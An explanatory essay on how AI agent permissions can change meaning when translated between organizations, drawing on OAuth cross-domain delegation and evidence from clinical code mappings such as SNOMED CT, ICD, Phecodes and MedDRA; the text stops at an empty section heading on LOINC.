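# Shared vocabularies for AI agent permissions across organizations, and the evidence from health care

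## What two organizations must agree on before a permission means the same to both

An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that takes actions in other software on behalf of a person or an organization. It may read a calendar, book a flight or request a prescription refill from a pharmacy. Much of this work involves more than one organization. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital's agent that submits a patient's treatment details to an insurance company's agent, which verifies the coverage. In such a case, one organization decides what the agent may do, and a second, which runs the system the agent is trying to use, decides whether to allow the action.

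Both decisions depend on named permissions, and the same name can mean different things in different organizations. An agent that works across organizations therefore needs both access control and semantic interoperability. Access control is the branch of computer security concerned with who may do what to which resource. Semantic interoperability is about whether a term keeps its meaning when it passes from one organization's records to another's, a problem librarians and medical informaticians worked on long before AI agents existed.

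### How an agent gets its authority

The issuer is the organization that grants an agent its authority, and the receiver is the organization whose system the agent asks to act. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegating a task means handing over authority and assigning responsibility for the outcome, as well as dividing up the work.

Software usually conveys authority through a token. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) defines an access token as a string that denotes "a specific scope, lifetime, and other access attributes". In Hardt's example, a person wants a printing service to fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site. Giving the service her password would open her whole account to it. A token lets the service get the photos without seeing the password. The token's scope names the permission, which could be *read photos*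 or, to take an example from *Overlaying Governance* (2026), permission to edit proposals but not budgets.

In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) finds existing methods adequate while an agent stays in one trust domain, meaning a set of systems, such as a single company's, where one authority decides who gets in and what they may do. They may fall short once the agent leaves that domain.

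*OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to carry authority from one organization to another. Suppose a hospital's agent needs something from a pharmacy. The agent first locates the pharmacy's authorization server, which issues the pharmacy's tokens. It then takes the token it already holds to the hospital's own authorization server and exchanges it for a signed grant addressed to the pharmacy. When the agent presents this grant, the pharmacy's server checks the signature against the hospital's public key and must refuse if it cannot identify the person the agent is acting for. If the checks pass, the pharmacy's server issues a new token, which the agent uses to make its request. The hospital is still the issuer because the authority came from there, even though the last token came from the pharmacy.

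As the grant passes between them, either server may add, remove or change its statements. The same user may have different account names on the two sides, or a bank may want to tell a payment company a customer's transaction limit but not the type of account. This translation turns one organization's permission into another's. Schwenkschuster and colleagues warn that both ends must "agree on the semantics" of what passes between them, but they do not define how to represent the translated statements.

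Many scopes name a resource, such as a folder or a database. South and colleagues distinguish these from permissions that name a task, such as drafting a financial report. A task class is a named category of work that an agent may be authorized to do, such as renewing a prescription. South and colleagues think machine-readable permission languages suit resources, which an administrator can list and group, better than open-ended tasks, so they recommend controlling resources first. That is sensible for keeping an agent out of the finance folder, but it helps less with prescriptions. A renewal and a change of drug may both write to the same record in the same pharmacy system, so a permission has to name the task to distinguish them.

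### Format, meaning and application

Agreement on format means that the receiver's software can read the request, which includes finding the fields where it expects them, verifying the signature and confirming that the token has not expired. The standards for this are fairly advanced. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that current agent protocols already standardize how the two ends authenticate each other and how they express coarse scopes. Duende Software's *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (2026) reports that the steering group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, the main standards body for internet protocols, has approved the cross-domain method described above. A format check will catch a forged signature or a missing field, but it will not catch a term that the two organizations spell the same way and understand differently.

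Agreement on meaning is harder to get. For example, a hospital might authorize its agent to "renew a prescription", meaning the same drug at the same dose. The pharmacy also has a "renew" permission, but it covers substituting a similar drug as well. If a patient takes 20 mg of atorvastatin, which lowers cholesterol, the hospital means more atorvastatin at 20 mg, while the pharmacy may also allow rosuvastatin, a different drug of the same family, if atorvastatin is out of stock. Each definition is reasonable within its own organization, and under OAuth, the common framework for tokens, each authorization server defines its own scope names. Ordinary language has the same problem. South and colleagues note that people interpret phrases like "sensitive data" differently depending on context.

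Even a shared written definition does not settle every case. If the pharmacy adopts the hospital's wording, "same drug, same dose", the two may still disagree about whether two 10 mg tablets are the same dose as one 20 mg tablet, or whether another manufacturer's version is the same drug. They must also agree on application, which means agreeing on whether a given act falls under a term whose definition they both accept.

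Utah faced a question of this kind in 2026, when it let a company called Doctronic renew prescriptions by AI. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes this as the first state-approved program in the country to let an AI system legally take part in such decisions. The agreement, as quoted in the Utah Medical Licensing Board's letter to the state of April 20 (2026), covers renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for medicines that a licensed provider has already prescribed. The state and the board disagreed about what this work involves, although the task class looks clear. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* treats the renewals as routine administrative work. According to KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?*, the board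 holds that each refill requires a reassessment, a watch for side effects and a check for new drug interactions. The directors of the two state offices involved replied to the letter the next day with their reasons for continuing the pilot.

This dispute is partly about who may practice medicine, which a shared vocabulary can't settle. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reports that the law limits prescribing to licensed professionals and that Utah could proceed only because a "regulatory sandbox" lets its officials waive laws. The dispute is also about what a renewal contains, which matters to the pharmacy that receives it. The system sends approved renewals straight to the patient's pharmacy, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes a scheme that relaxes medical review in stages.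 For each group of medicines, a physician must check the first 250 renewals before they go to the pharmacy. For another 1,000, the physician's check comes only after the renewal has gone out. After that, the system works alone unless its own rules call for a clinician. "Renewal" can therefore mean three different amounts of medical review, and a pharmacist who assumes that a physician recently looked at the request may be wrong. The AI has completed few renewals so far, fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January through September.

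### Mapping one permission onto another

Where two vocabularies differ, someone has to write a mapping, which states that a term in one corresponds to a term in the other. *Terminology Fundamentals*, a guide from HL7, the standards body for health data exchange, gives an ISO definition in which a mapping also follows a documented rationale and serves "a given purpose". A mapping runs in one direction. The reverse is often valid, but HL7's *Resource ConceptMap* cautions against assuming so.

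HL7's *ConceptMapRelationship* (2023) contains a short list of possible relations between a source term and a target term. With the issuer's permission as the source and the receiver's as the target, the main ones work out like this:

| Relation | Small example | What the receiver then allows |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | "Cancel appointment" to "delete booking", if both free the slot and notify the patient | Exactly what the issuer granted |
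| Source narrower than target | "View lab results" to "view medical record" | Lab results, plus notes and scans that the issuer never mentioned |
| Source broader than target | "View medical record" to "view lab results" | Lab results only |
| Related, exact relationship unknown | "Renew a prescription" to "manage medications", where nobody has written down what "manage" includes | Impossible to predict |

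Let *I* be the set of acts that the issuer's term covers and *R* the set that the receiver's term covers. If the receiver treats the two terms as the same, it wrongly grants every act in *R* that is not in *I*, and wrongly refuses every act in *I* that is not in *R*. Equivalent terms produce neither error. If *R* contains all of *I* and more, the receiver only grants too much, and if *I* contains all of *R* and more, it only refuses too much. If the terms partly overlap, it does both. HL7's list has no separate code for overlap, so such a pair would presumably be coded as "related".

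The prescription example is a case of over-granting. The agent has a valid token with the scope "renew", which the pharmacy permits. The agent finds that atorvastatin is out of stock and accepts rosuvastatin instead. The pharmacy has followed its own rules, but nobody at the hospital authorized the agent to change the drug, and the physician may have chosen atorvastatin for a reason, such as the patient's kidney function. South and colleagues imagine a similar failure in which a physician's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with credentials that do not specify its limits. The portal treats the agent as having a physician's full powers and gives it access to every patient record.

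Suppose the pharmacy also has a narrower permission, "repeat last supply", which covers only the same drug, dose and manufacturer. If the hospital maps its "renew" to this term, the agent can no longer change the drug. But it also cannot renew the prescription when the pharmacy has switched to another maker's atorvastatin, even though the hospital would have allowed that. The patient then goes without the drug, or someone has to make a phone call.

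A wrongful refusal is easier to notice than a wrongful grant. It produces an error message and an annoyed patient or nurse who wants it fixed, whereas a wrongful grant leaves a completed order and a log with no errors. South and colleagues describe the same split when designers misjudge which requests need human approval, with the result being either too many prompts or critical operations "slipping through unnoticed". A wrongful refusal is also easier to undo, because the pharmacy can later grant a request it refused but cannot take back a tablet that the patient has swallowed. Tomašev and colleagues ask for stricter controls on irreversible tasks for this reason. Both differences favor using the narrower term in cases of doubt and failing closed, which means refusing a request whenever the receiver cannot establish its meaning.

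But refusal can also cause harm. A patient who misses a week of some medicines can end up in hospital. Constant requests for approval also wear people down until they approve without reading, and agents again get more permission than they should.

The hospital could attach a condition, "no substitution", which solves the problem if the pharmacy's system has a field for the condition and enforces it. But someone at the hospital must first know that the pharmacy's "renew" includes substitution, so the dangerous differences are those that neither side has noticed.

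Permissions are harder to preserve when they pass through more than two organizations. Suppose the pharmacy passes some orders on to a mail-order partner. If every step maps to an equivalent or narrower term, the partner cannot allow anything the hospital did not grant, though there may be little left for it to allow. A single step to a broader term breaks this guarantee, and a narrower term later in the chain will not necessarily restore it. For example, the partner might accept renewals "for items in stock only", which is narrower than the pharmacy's "renew" but still allows rosuvastatin. General web vocabularies face the same problem. *SKOS Simple Knowledge Organization System Reference* (Miles and Bechhofer, 2009) sets out a model for linking thesauri and classification schemes, which includes a relation for terms close enough to interchange in some searches. The definition in W3C's *skos:closeMatch*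 does not allow software to chain this relation from one vocabulary to a second and on to a third, because of the risk of "compound errors".

A mapping between permissions is therefore a kind of grant. Whoever records the hospital's "renew" as equivalent to the pharmacy's gives the agent the power to change drugs, even if that person has no authority to grant it. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) identifies a similar gap in a rulebook for dataspaces, which are networks where organizations share data under negotiated contracts. The rulebook recommends AI for mapping between data models but does not settle who authorizes a mapping that an agent produces.

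### Why compare with health care, and where the comparison is weaker

Health care has been translating terms between vocabularies for longer than almost any other sector. Hospitals, laboratories, insurers, pharmacies and public health agencies all record the same patients for different purposes, and none of them can dictate the vocabulary to the rest. Some of the vocabularies are old and have been revised many times. Researchers have also measured errors by giving the same record to several coders or by checking a crosswalk (a table of mappings between two vocabularies) against expert judgment. They have little comparable evidence on agent permissions yet.

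HL7 acknowledges that concepts often can't be aligned perfectly and that sufficiently similar terms are enough for some uses. It also says that the right mapping depends on its use, so the right translation from SNOMED CT, a detailed clinical terminology, to ICD-10, a coarser classification, can differ between billing and data analysis.

The comparison is weaker in one important respect. Most clinical codes describe facts, whereas permissions authorize actions, so different translation errors are dangerous. If a coder translates "viral pneumonia" to the broader "pneumonia", the record loses detail but remains true. If the coder translates "pneumonia" to the narrower "viral pneumonia", the record asserts something that nobody established. HL7's rules are consistent with this, since they require a comment on a finished mapping when the source is broader than the target, but not when it is narrower.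 With permissions, the dangerous error is translating to a broader term, which HL7's rules allow without comment and which gives a hospital's agent the power to substitute drugs.

The timing also differs. A diagnosis code usually arrives after the event, and a clinician who doubts it can often check the original notes. When a receiver translates a permission, an agent may act on the translation within seconds, before anyone has read it. Error rates from clinical coding can therefore give some idea of how often two organizations' terms will fail to match, but they are a poor guide to the resulting harm. That harm depends on the direction of each error, which a single percentage of agreement does not show.

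## SNOMED CT to ICD: how diagnosis codes are translated and what is lost

A hospital often has to state the same diagnosis in two vocabularies. A physician records it in the chart in enough detail to guide treatment, possibly using SNOMED CT. A coding professional later reports it to a government agency or an insurer in a coarser form, which may be some version of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). Translating between the two vocabularies loses meaning, even though each has an owner and a published rulebook.

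Clinicians use SNOMED CT to record what they find, at whatever level of detail they have. Each entry is a concept, formally defined by its links to other concepts. "Eosinophilic peritonitis", for example, is defined as a kind of peritonitis that involves a particular sort of inflammation and affects the lining of the abdomen. The Bennett Institute's *ICD-10 to SNOMED CT mapping tool*, a guide from a health data group at Oxford, reports that SNOMED CT has over 200,000 concepts, compared with 14,000 codes in ICD-10.

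The World Health Organization (WHO) designed ICD-10 for counting diseases and deaths. Every case should fall into exactly one category, so the codes are mutually exclusive, and leftover codes such as "Other peritonitis" cover cases that have no specific code. The meaning of a leftover code therefore depends on which specific codes exist. If WHO added a code for another kind of peritonitis, "Other peritonitis" would cover fewer cases, even though its wording stayed the same.

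The US National Center for Health Statistics expanded ICD-10 into ICD-10-CM, which American hospitals also use for billing. Wu, Gifford and colleagues (2019), in *Mapping ICD-10 and ICD-10-CM Codes to Phecodes*, counted 94,201 ICD-10-CM codes and 12,027 ICD-10 codes in the same reference database. SNOMED CT diagnoses rarely contain some of the added detail, such as which ear is infected or whether this is the patient's first visit for a fracture. So either vocabulary may hold a distinction that the other lacks.

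### How the official map works

SNOMED International, which owns SNOMED CT, worked with WHO to develop a map from it to ICD-10. The *SNOMED CT to ICD-10 Map Specification* illustrates the intended use with an imaginary hospital patient, Jones. The physician keeps a list of Jones's problems in SNOMED CT and updates it at discharge. Software then uses the map and other facts in the record, such as Jones's age and sex, to propose ICD-10 codes. A coding professional reviews and edits the codes before the hospital submits them for national statistics. SNOMED International states that the map does not completely automate coding or optimize codes for billing.

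The specialist who writes a map entry first works out what the SNOMED CT concept means, using only its full name and formal links, and may not guess what a clinician probably had in mind. Names alone can mislead: some word-matching software would file eosinophilic peritonitis under disorders of white blood cells, because eosinophils are white blood cells. The formal links show that the disease is an inflammation of the peritoneum, so the correct target is "Other peritonitis". The specialist then looks for candidate codes in ICD-10's alphabetical index and checks WHO's notes on what each code excludes.

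One SNOMED CT concept can map to no ICD-10 code, to one, or to several. "Accidental warfarin overdose" needs two: T45.5 for poisoning by an anticoagulant, and X44 for accidental exposure to a drug. For each code that a concept needs, the map has a group of rules. The software tests the rules in order and takes the first one that holds. The concept "Infertile" shows how this works, since ICD-10 has separate codes for women and men:

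| Order | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The record states that the patient is female | N97.9, female infertility |
| 2 | The record states that the patient is male | N46, male infertility |
| 3 | Otherwise | No ICD-10 code; the entry carries status code 447638001 |

The ICD code can also depend on the patient's age. On WHO's advice, "bronchitis" with no further detail maps to acute bronchitis if the patient is under 15, and to bronchitis of unspecified type otherwise.

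The status code 447638001 means "Map source concept cannot be classified with available data". Editors also use it when a concept lies outside ICD-10's scope, as many normal findings do, or when ICD-10 requires more detail than the concept contains. Separate codes cover SNOMED CT concepts that are themselves ambiguous and ambiguous guidance from WHO. Recording why a mapping failed is a useful precedent for agent permissions. A translation table could record that "renew a prescription" has no counterpart at the pharmacy until the request also specifies whether the pharmacy may substitute another drug. The receiver would then refuse the incomplete request, and both sides would know which fact was missing.

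In other cases, the map fills the gap with a default. The concept "Poisoning by salicylate", the family of drugs that includes aspirin, does not indicate whether the patient took the drug by accident or on purpose. ICD-10 has codes for undetermined intent, but WHO's guidance is to assume an accident. The concept therefore gets the same two codes as "Accidental poisoning by salicylates", and readers of the statistics cannot separate poisonings that a clinician judged accidental from those where nobody recorded the intent. This default keeps national tables complete, but a permission map that worked the same way would grant permissions that the issuer never decided to give.

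The map also doesn't label how closely each ICD-10 code matches its SNOMED CT concept, though such labels would be the most useful ones for permissions. SNOMED International's *Scope and Procedures* explains that a code for the degree of correspondence is "usually not appropriate" because the two vocabularies represent information so differently. An entry links a concept to the ICD-10 code that covers it, and the status "properly classified" means only that the concept is in the right category. The user cannot tell from the entry whether the ICD-10 code is equivalent to the concept or much broader.

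The American version of the map is used mainly for billing. SNOMED International's *Mapping SNOMED CT to ICD-10-CM Technical Specifications* (2025) recommends that a clinician or professional coder review the suggested codes, and does not guarantee that an insurer will pay for them. The specification also contains clear cases of semantic loss, where the target term drops a distinction made in the source term. "Abnormal perimenopausal bleeding" maps to "Other specified menopausal and perimenopausal disorders", and the rules forbid a second code for the bleeding, so nothing in the result shows a reviewer that this detail is missing. The map handles a fracture of the ulna, a bone of the forearm, more carefully. ICD-10-CM requires a final character for the type of visit, which the SNOMED CT concept lacks, so the map puts a question mark there to show that the code is incomplete and prompts the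 user for the information.

The two maps also define childhood and infancy differently. Where the official ICD guidance sets no age limits, the international map ends childhood at the 19th birthday and infancy at the second. The American map ends childhood at the 18th birthday and infancy at the first. If a rule applies only to children, the two maps could therefore give an 18-year-old different codes for the same SNOMED CT concept.

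### One birth code and three entries

Many researchers convert hospital records to OMOP, a common data model maintained by the research network OHDSI, so that they can run a single query on records from many hospitals. OMOP stores diagnoses as SNOMED CT concepts, so a hospital that holds ICD codes has to translate them to SNOMED CT, the opposite direction from the official map. *Data model harmonization for the All Of Us Research Program* (Klann, Joss and colleagues, 2019) describes such a conversion for a US project that aims to collect health records and genetic data from a million people.

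One of their examples is V37.0, a code from ICD-9-CM, the American system before ICD-10-CM. They give its label as "Other multiple, mates liveborn and stillborn, born in hospital", where "mates" are the other babies from the same pregnancy. OMOP maps this code to the SNOMED CT concepts "multiple birth", "live birth" and "stillbirth", so one hospital entry becomes three in the research database.

Suppose a researcher searches that database for live births. The search returns the record because one of its entries is "live birth". But the original code described a multiple birth with a mixed outcome, which a study of ordinary live births may have good reason to exclude, so Klann and colleagues count the record as a potential false positive. A search for stillbirths returns the same record. The researcher could search for records with all three concepts, but only after learning that the conversion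 splits the code. Even then, a woman who had live twins in one year and a stillbirth in another might match, because the three entries don't show whether they came from the same event.

The loss may be worse than this. The commercial lookup page *2015 ICD-9-CM Diagnosis Code V37.2* gives the label of the corresponding code for births outside a hospital as "unspecified whether mates liveborn or stillborn". If V37.0 has the same wording apart from the place of birth, then the hospital recorded that it did not know whether the other babies were born alive, and the conversion turned this into a statement that a stillbirth took place. The page also indexes V37.2 under liveborn infants, which suggests that the code belongs in the chart of a baby who survived, and that the conversion would put the entry "stillbirth" in that child's record.

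SNOMED CT used to have a better target. Find-A-Code's *[V]Other multiple birth, mates live and stillborn* lists a concept with that name, removed in January 2009. Researchers using the newer ICD-10-CM codes have the opposite problem. In *Multiple Birth concept*, a thread on OHDSI's forum, a user who wants to study stillbirths complains that the codes for births where every baby lived map to the same "Multiple birth" concept as the codes for mixed outcomes. The user proposes two new concepts, but another participant expects SNOMED International to refuse them.

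SNOMED International's *Management of the concept Single live birth (finding)* addresses a request to clarify the term "Single live birth", which could mean a pregnancy with one baby or a pregnancy with several babies of whom one survived. The term appears to have been copied from ICD-10 without the list of other birth outcomes that makes its meaning fairly clear there. British records use the concept heavily, so many clinicians have presumably chosen it without noticing the ambiguity. A scope name copied from one company's permission list could become ambiguous in the same way without the other names on the list.

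Splits like that of V37.0 are common. In the conversion that Klann and colleagues built, 14,000 terms each turn into between two and five new ones. Many splits do little harm, and a researcher who doubts a translation can check the original code. *Effect of vocabulary mapping for conditions on phenotype cohorts* (Hripcsak, Levine and colleagues, 2018) points out that OMOP keeps that code next to the translated one. A receiver could likewise store the issuer's own term beside its translation. An auditor could then discover that "renew" had changed its meaning in translation, although the patient may already have taken the drug by then.

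### Coverage and fidelity

A crosswalk can fail on coverage, the share of source terms that have any target, or on fidelity, how well the target preserves the source term's meaning. *Lost in transformation* (Nestor, Krishna Murthy and colleagues, October 2026) reports measurements of both for kidney disease.

The researchers searched for ICD codes connected with the kidney, had specialists remove the irrelevant ones, and kept the 585 codes that at least two patients in a New York health system had. These codes covered 571,435 patients. They then mapped each code to four research vocabularies: SNOMED CT; Phecodes, a set of broad disease groups for genetic research; HPO, which describes the features of genetic diseases; and OMIM, which describes the inherited disorders themselves. Three kidney specialists independently compared the wording of each ICD code with the wording of its target. They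 rated a mapping good if it preserved the clinical meaning, fair if it lost some detail, and poor if it lost the meaning. The researchers used the median of the three ratings.

| Target | ICD codes with a target | Good | Fair | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phecodes | 558 (95%) | 120 (22%) | 223 (40%) | 215 (39%) |
| SNOMED CT | 202 (35%) | 200 (99%) | 2 (1%) | 0 |
| HPO | 70 (12%) | 69 (99%) | 1 (1%) | 0 |
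| OMIM | 76 (13%) | 73 (96%) | 3 (4%) | 0 |

The specialists rated only the mappings that existed, so the 99% for SNOMED CT leaves out the 383 codes with no SNOMED CT target. Of all 585 codes, 34% have a good translation in SNOMED CT and 21% have one in Phecodes. If fair translations also count, the figures rise to 35% for SNOMED CT and 59% for Phecodes, so the better vocabulary depends on how much loss the user can accept.

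The crosswalk also contributes to SNOMED CT's low coverage. Nestor and colleagues took these links from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a US database that connects nearly 200 medical vocabularies, rather than from the official map. OHDSI explains that UMLS groups synonyms. A crosswalk built from synonyms will contain few bad matches but leave many terms unmatched, so both figures are roughly what one would expect from this method and should not be taken as a judgment of SNOMED CT itself.

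Accepting vague targets makes it easy to raise a mapping's coverage. *Evaluation of SNOMED CT Grouper Accuracy and Coverage* mentions an ICD-10 code for assessing a patient with chronic liver disease before a transplant. The code's SNOMED CT target is "patient encounter status", because nothing closer exists. This counts as a mapping, although the target omits the liver disease and the transplant.

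Phecodes are deliberately broad. Nestor and colleagues explain that merging related codes puts more patients in each group and makes it practical to compare genes with thousands of diseases at once. Wu and colleagues give an example in which three ICD-9-CM codes for depression became one Phecode. Merging seems to work for these genetic comparisons. Wu and colleagues also tested a genetic variant linked to heart disease in 13,900 adults, once with Phecodes derived from ICD-9-CM and once with those derived from ICD-10-CM. Both analyses found the known association with coronary atherosclerosis, with the same odds ratio of 1.60.

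Phecodes can be too coarse for a kidney specialist. Nestor and colleagues give the example of IgA nephropathy and membranous nephropathy, which have different causes, outlooks and treatments but can end up in one Phecode. They consider Phecodes appropriate for studying only whether patients had acute kidney injury, but suggest SNOMED CT or the original ICD codes for rare diseases.

These examples make the effect of merging on fidelity look more certain than it is. Where ten or more ICD codes shared a Phecode, the specialists rated only 6% of the mappings good. Across the Phecode mappings, more merging was associated with lower ratings after adjustment for ICD version, number of patients and type of disease (odds ratio 0.75, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.92). But the 558 mappings lead to only 87 Phecodes, and mappings that share a Phecode are not independent evidence. When Nestor and colleagues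 allowed for this clustering, the estimate stayed at 0.75 but the interval widened to 0.50 to 1.14 (P = 0.177), which is compatible with no effect. Merging also cannot fully explain the poor ratings. The specialists rated 60% of the mappings poor for the 20 ICD codes that did not share a Phecode, so a target can be too broad even when only one code maps to it.

Regulators receive reports of side effects coded in a vocabulary called MedDRA, so an analyst who wants to check whether a suspected side effect also shows up in hospital records has to connect MedDRA with the ICD. *Evaluating MedDRA-to-ICD terminology mappings* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) combined the mappings from UMLS and OMOP and found an ICD counterpart for 27% of MedDRA's preferred terms. Reviewers with clinical training examined 1,804 of the mapped pairs from UMLS and judged 51% to be exact matches, though by a strict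 standard. In another 42%, the MedDRA term was broader, as when "drug abuse" is paired with "cocaine abuse".

As with "pneumonia" and "viral pneumonia", the narrower target is worse here, because an analyst who translates a report from MedDRA to the ICD adds cocaine that was not in the original.

Zhang and colleagues also checked a sample of 2,400 MedDRA terms without a counterpart for missed matches, and found an exact ICD match for only 56. Most of the gap therefore exists because the ICD has no equivalent terms, and better matching could not close it. The same may be true of agent permissions. If a pharmacy's system has no permission limited to the same drug and dose, a crosswalk cannot create one.

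### Why patient cohorts can survive a lossy translation

Hripcsak and colleagues measured how translation affects whether a study ends up with the right patients. Their results were much more favorable than the kidney ratings for Phecodes.

The researchers took nine published definitions of patient groups, such as people with type 1 diabetes, Crohn's disease or appendicitis. Each definition listed ICD-9-CM codes, and a patient with any of them belonged to the group. The researchers applied each list to the original records of a New York hospital system with over five million patients. They then translated both the records and the lists to SNOMED CT and compared the groups from before and after translation.

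When experts translated the lists by hand, wrongly included and wrongly omitted patients together came to at most 0.15% of the true group for records that used ICD-9-CM, and at most 0.26% for records that also included ICD-10-CM. Four of the nine definitions produced no errors. For comparison, Hripcsak and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that 14% of diagnosis codes are wrong before translation.

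Lists translated by software did worse than hand-made ones, with errors of up to 10% and one outlier above 250%. For attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, automatic translation wrongly added 1,362 patients to a true group of 14,399, while a hand-made list left out 19 who belonged. The outlier was for rheumatoid arthritis, where one automatic method included every concept narrower than the translated ones. It added 25,103 patients who did not belong, compared with 9,655 who did. Writing a list by hand took between an hour and two days.

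The type 1 diabetes group shows where the remaining errors come from. ICD-9-CM has separate codes for diabetic coma in type 1 and type 2 diabetes, but both map to the SNOMED CT concept "Coma associated with diabetes mellitus", so the translated code no longer shows which type the patient had. This doesn't affect a study of diabetes in general, which would include both codes. A study of type 1 diabetes has to either include the merged concept, along with some type 2 patients, or exclude it and perhaps miss some type 1 patients.

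This can be put more generally. Let *f* be a map that gives each source code one target, and let *S* be the set of source codes that a study wants. After the translation the study can only choose whole targets, and choosing all the targets of *S* brings back every source code that leads to them, a set written *f*⁻¹(*f*(*S*)). The study gets exactly what it wanted only if

*f*⁻¹(*f*(*S*)) = *S*,

which means that no target combines a code inside *S* with a code outside it. The map *f* is the same for every study, but *S* is not. The same crosswalk can therefore be perfect for one study and misleading for the next, and no single figure for its quality will fit both.

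Even when the condition is not met, many patients still end up in the right group. A person with type 1 diabetes usually has several codes that indicate it, so a study can drop the merged coma concept and still find that person through another code. An error occurs only if a patient's classification depends on the ambiguous concept alone. Hripcsak and colleagues suggest that this redundancy may partly explain their low error rates. Another possible reason is that the most heavily used codes tend to have better matches.

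The two studies conflict less than their headline numbers make it appear. The poor ratings in the kidney study were for Phecodes, whereas Hripcsak and colleagues translated to SNOMED CT, which did well in both. The kidney specialists also judged the wording of each code separately, and they marked a mapping down for losing a distinction even if no study would need it. Hripcsak and colleagues counted misplaced patients for nine specific purposes, after experts had adjusted the lists to those purposes. They tested only those nine purposes, used data from one institution, and acknowledge that they cannot prove the misplaced patients were unimportant.

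Agent permissions have little of the redundancy that protected these cohorts. Whether the agent may change the drug depends on how the pharmacy interprets the single term "renew", and no other term can correct a misreading. The formula still applies, with *S* as the acts the hospital meant to allow. If the pharmacy's permission combines same-drug renewal with substitution, it is good enough to count monthly renewals but not to authorize one.

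### Rebuilding a list instead of translating it

The United States undertook a very large translation of diagnosis codes when it replaced ICD-9-CM with ICD-10-CM in October 2015. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that runs the main public insurance programs, published conversion tables in both directions, called the General Equivalence Mappings. Each entry has a flag showing whether the match is approximate. For example, the lookup page for the birth code V37.2 converts it "approximately" to an ICD-10-CM code for a liveborn infant of a multiple birth outside a hospital, which loses the information that nobody knew whether the other babies lived. The tables also leave some ICD-10-CM codes without an ICD-9-CM counterpart, so Wu and colleagues had to fill the gaps from other sources. Terms in the two vocabularies are not always equivalent, even though the vocabularies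 share an ancestor and an editor.

The Bennett Institute advises against translating lists of codes in most cases. It prefers to start from the clinical idea behind a list and write a new list in the target vocabulary. A list rarely records why the people who made it included one code and left out another. A translated list can look sensible and still contain mistakes, and the institute finds that spotting them is harder than writing a new list.

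It especially cautions against using the official map in reverse, from ICD-10 to SNOMED CT. Many detailed SNOMED CT concepts can share one broad ICD-10 code, so someone reversing the map has to choose among them. An ICD-10 code for asthma could correspond to current asthma, asthma in remission, exercise-induced asthma or an acute attack, and the code doesn't include the information needed to choose.

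The institute still built a translation tool, because no one wanted to rewrite the Global Burden of Disease study's many ICD-10 lists by hand. The tool checks each proposed SNOMED CT concept by looking up every ICD-10 code to which the official map sends it and counting how many of those codes were on the original list. If only a few were, the concept probably covers too much. A hospital could check a pharmacy's "renew" permission in a similar way, by listing the acts it allows and seeing which of them the hospital's own permission covers.

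*Translating and evaluating historic phenotyping algorithms using SNOMED CT* reports British researchers' attempt to replace each of 276 disease definitions in Read codes, an older British vocabulary, with a single SNOMED CT concept and everything beneath it. After manual review, they found a suitable concept for 257 definitions, and software had suggested the same one for 151 of these. Only 29 of the replacements selected exactly the same patients as the mapped Read list. About half, 135, scored above 0.9 on the F1 measure, which combines wrongly included and wrongly omitted cases and equals 1 when there are none. The definitions that were hard to replace were often mixtures of different diseases or leftover categories such as "other hemolytic anemia". A permission for "all other account actions" would probably be hard to replace too, since it has no meaning without the rest of the list.

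### Labeling mappings, and keeping them current

Many crosswalks don't label the kind of correspondence between codes, so some researchers now use language models to add these labels. *Large Language Model–Based Classification of ICD-10-CM to SNOMED Mappings* (Dymshyts, Ostropolets and Schuemie, 2026) used a model to judge 715 existing mappings from the ICD-10-CM chapter on mental disorders. Judging existing mappings is easier than finding new ones, which is the subject of research on automatic ontology matching.

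Their software first simplifies the wording of each ICD-10-CM code and accepts a pair as equal if the remaining words match. All other pairs go to OpenAI's o3 model, which classifies the target as equal, broader, narrower, both broader and narrower, or wrong. If the model's reported confidence is low or moderate, the software prompts it to reconsider, and a third call breaks any tie. A medical professional reviewed the results.

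Of the 715 mappings, 71.3% were labeled as equal, 21.5% as having a broader target, 6.3% as having a narrower one, and about 1% as incorrect. These percentages are approximate because the published counts add up to slightly more than 715. The reviewer changed 17 labels. The model had confused harmful use of a substance, abuse of it, and a disorder related to its use, which are close in everyday language but distinct in the vocabulary. Seventeen corrections in 715 is a low rate, so the method looks practical for sorting thousands of mappings into those that need attention and those that don't.

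The 71.3% figure, however, depends on a loose definition of equality. The rules treat two terms as equal if one is the only available subtype of the other. The simplification step also deletes words such as "unspecified" and "other", and phrases that begin with "without", on the view that the main condition is what matters. This is reasonable for diagnoses but would be dangerous for permissions, because "renew without substitution" would be shortened to "renew" and would then exactly match the pharmacy's broader "renew".

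A correct label can also go out of date. Dymshyts (2024) checked how later vocabulary releases had affected OHDSI's library of 599 patient group definitions and found at least one relevant change in 343 of them. Some changes resulted from new editorial policy at SNOMED International, and others from OHDSI's own corrections. The definitions gained 2,665 source codes and lost 854, mostly because of improved mappings. A definition could therefore select different patients from one release to the next even if its author had not edited it. If hospitals and pharmacies shared a permission crosswalk that was updated in this way, an improved mapping could suddenly widen an agent's permissions, unless each grant specified the crosswalk version under which the hospital issued it.

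## LOINC and SNOMED CT coding studies: whether organizations pick the same code

A hospital and a pharmacy could avoid translating between their permission lists by adopting a single list with one set of written definitions. This works only if their staff file the same act under the same term. Researchers have tested that assumption in health care with SNOMED CT and with LOINC, a vocabulary for laboratory tests.

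### How LOINC names a test

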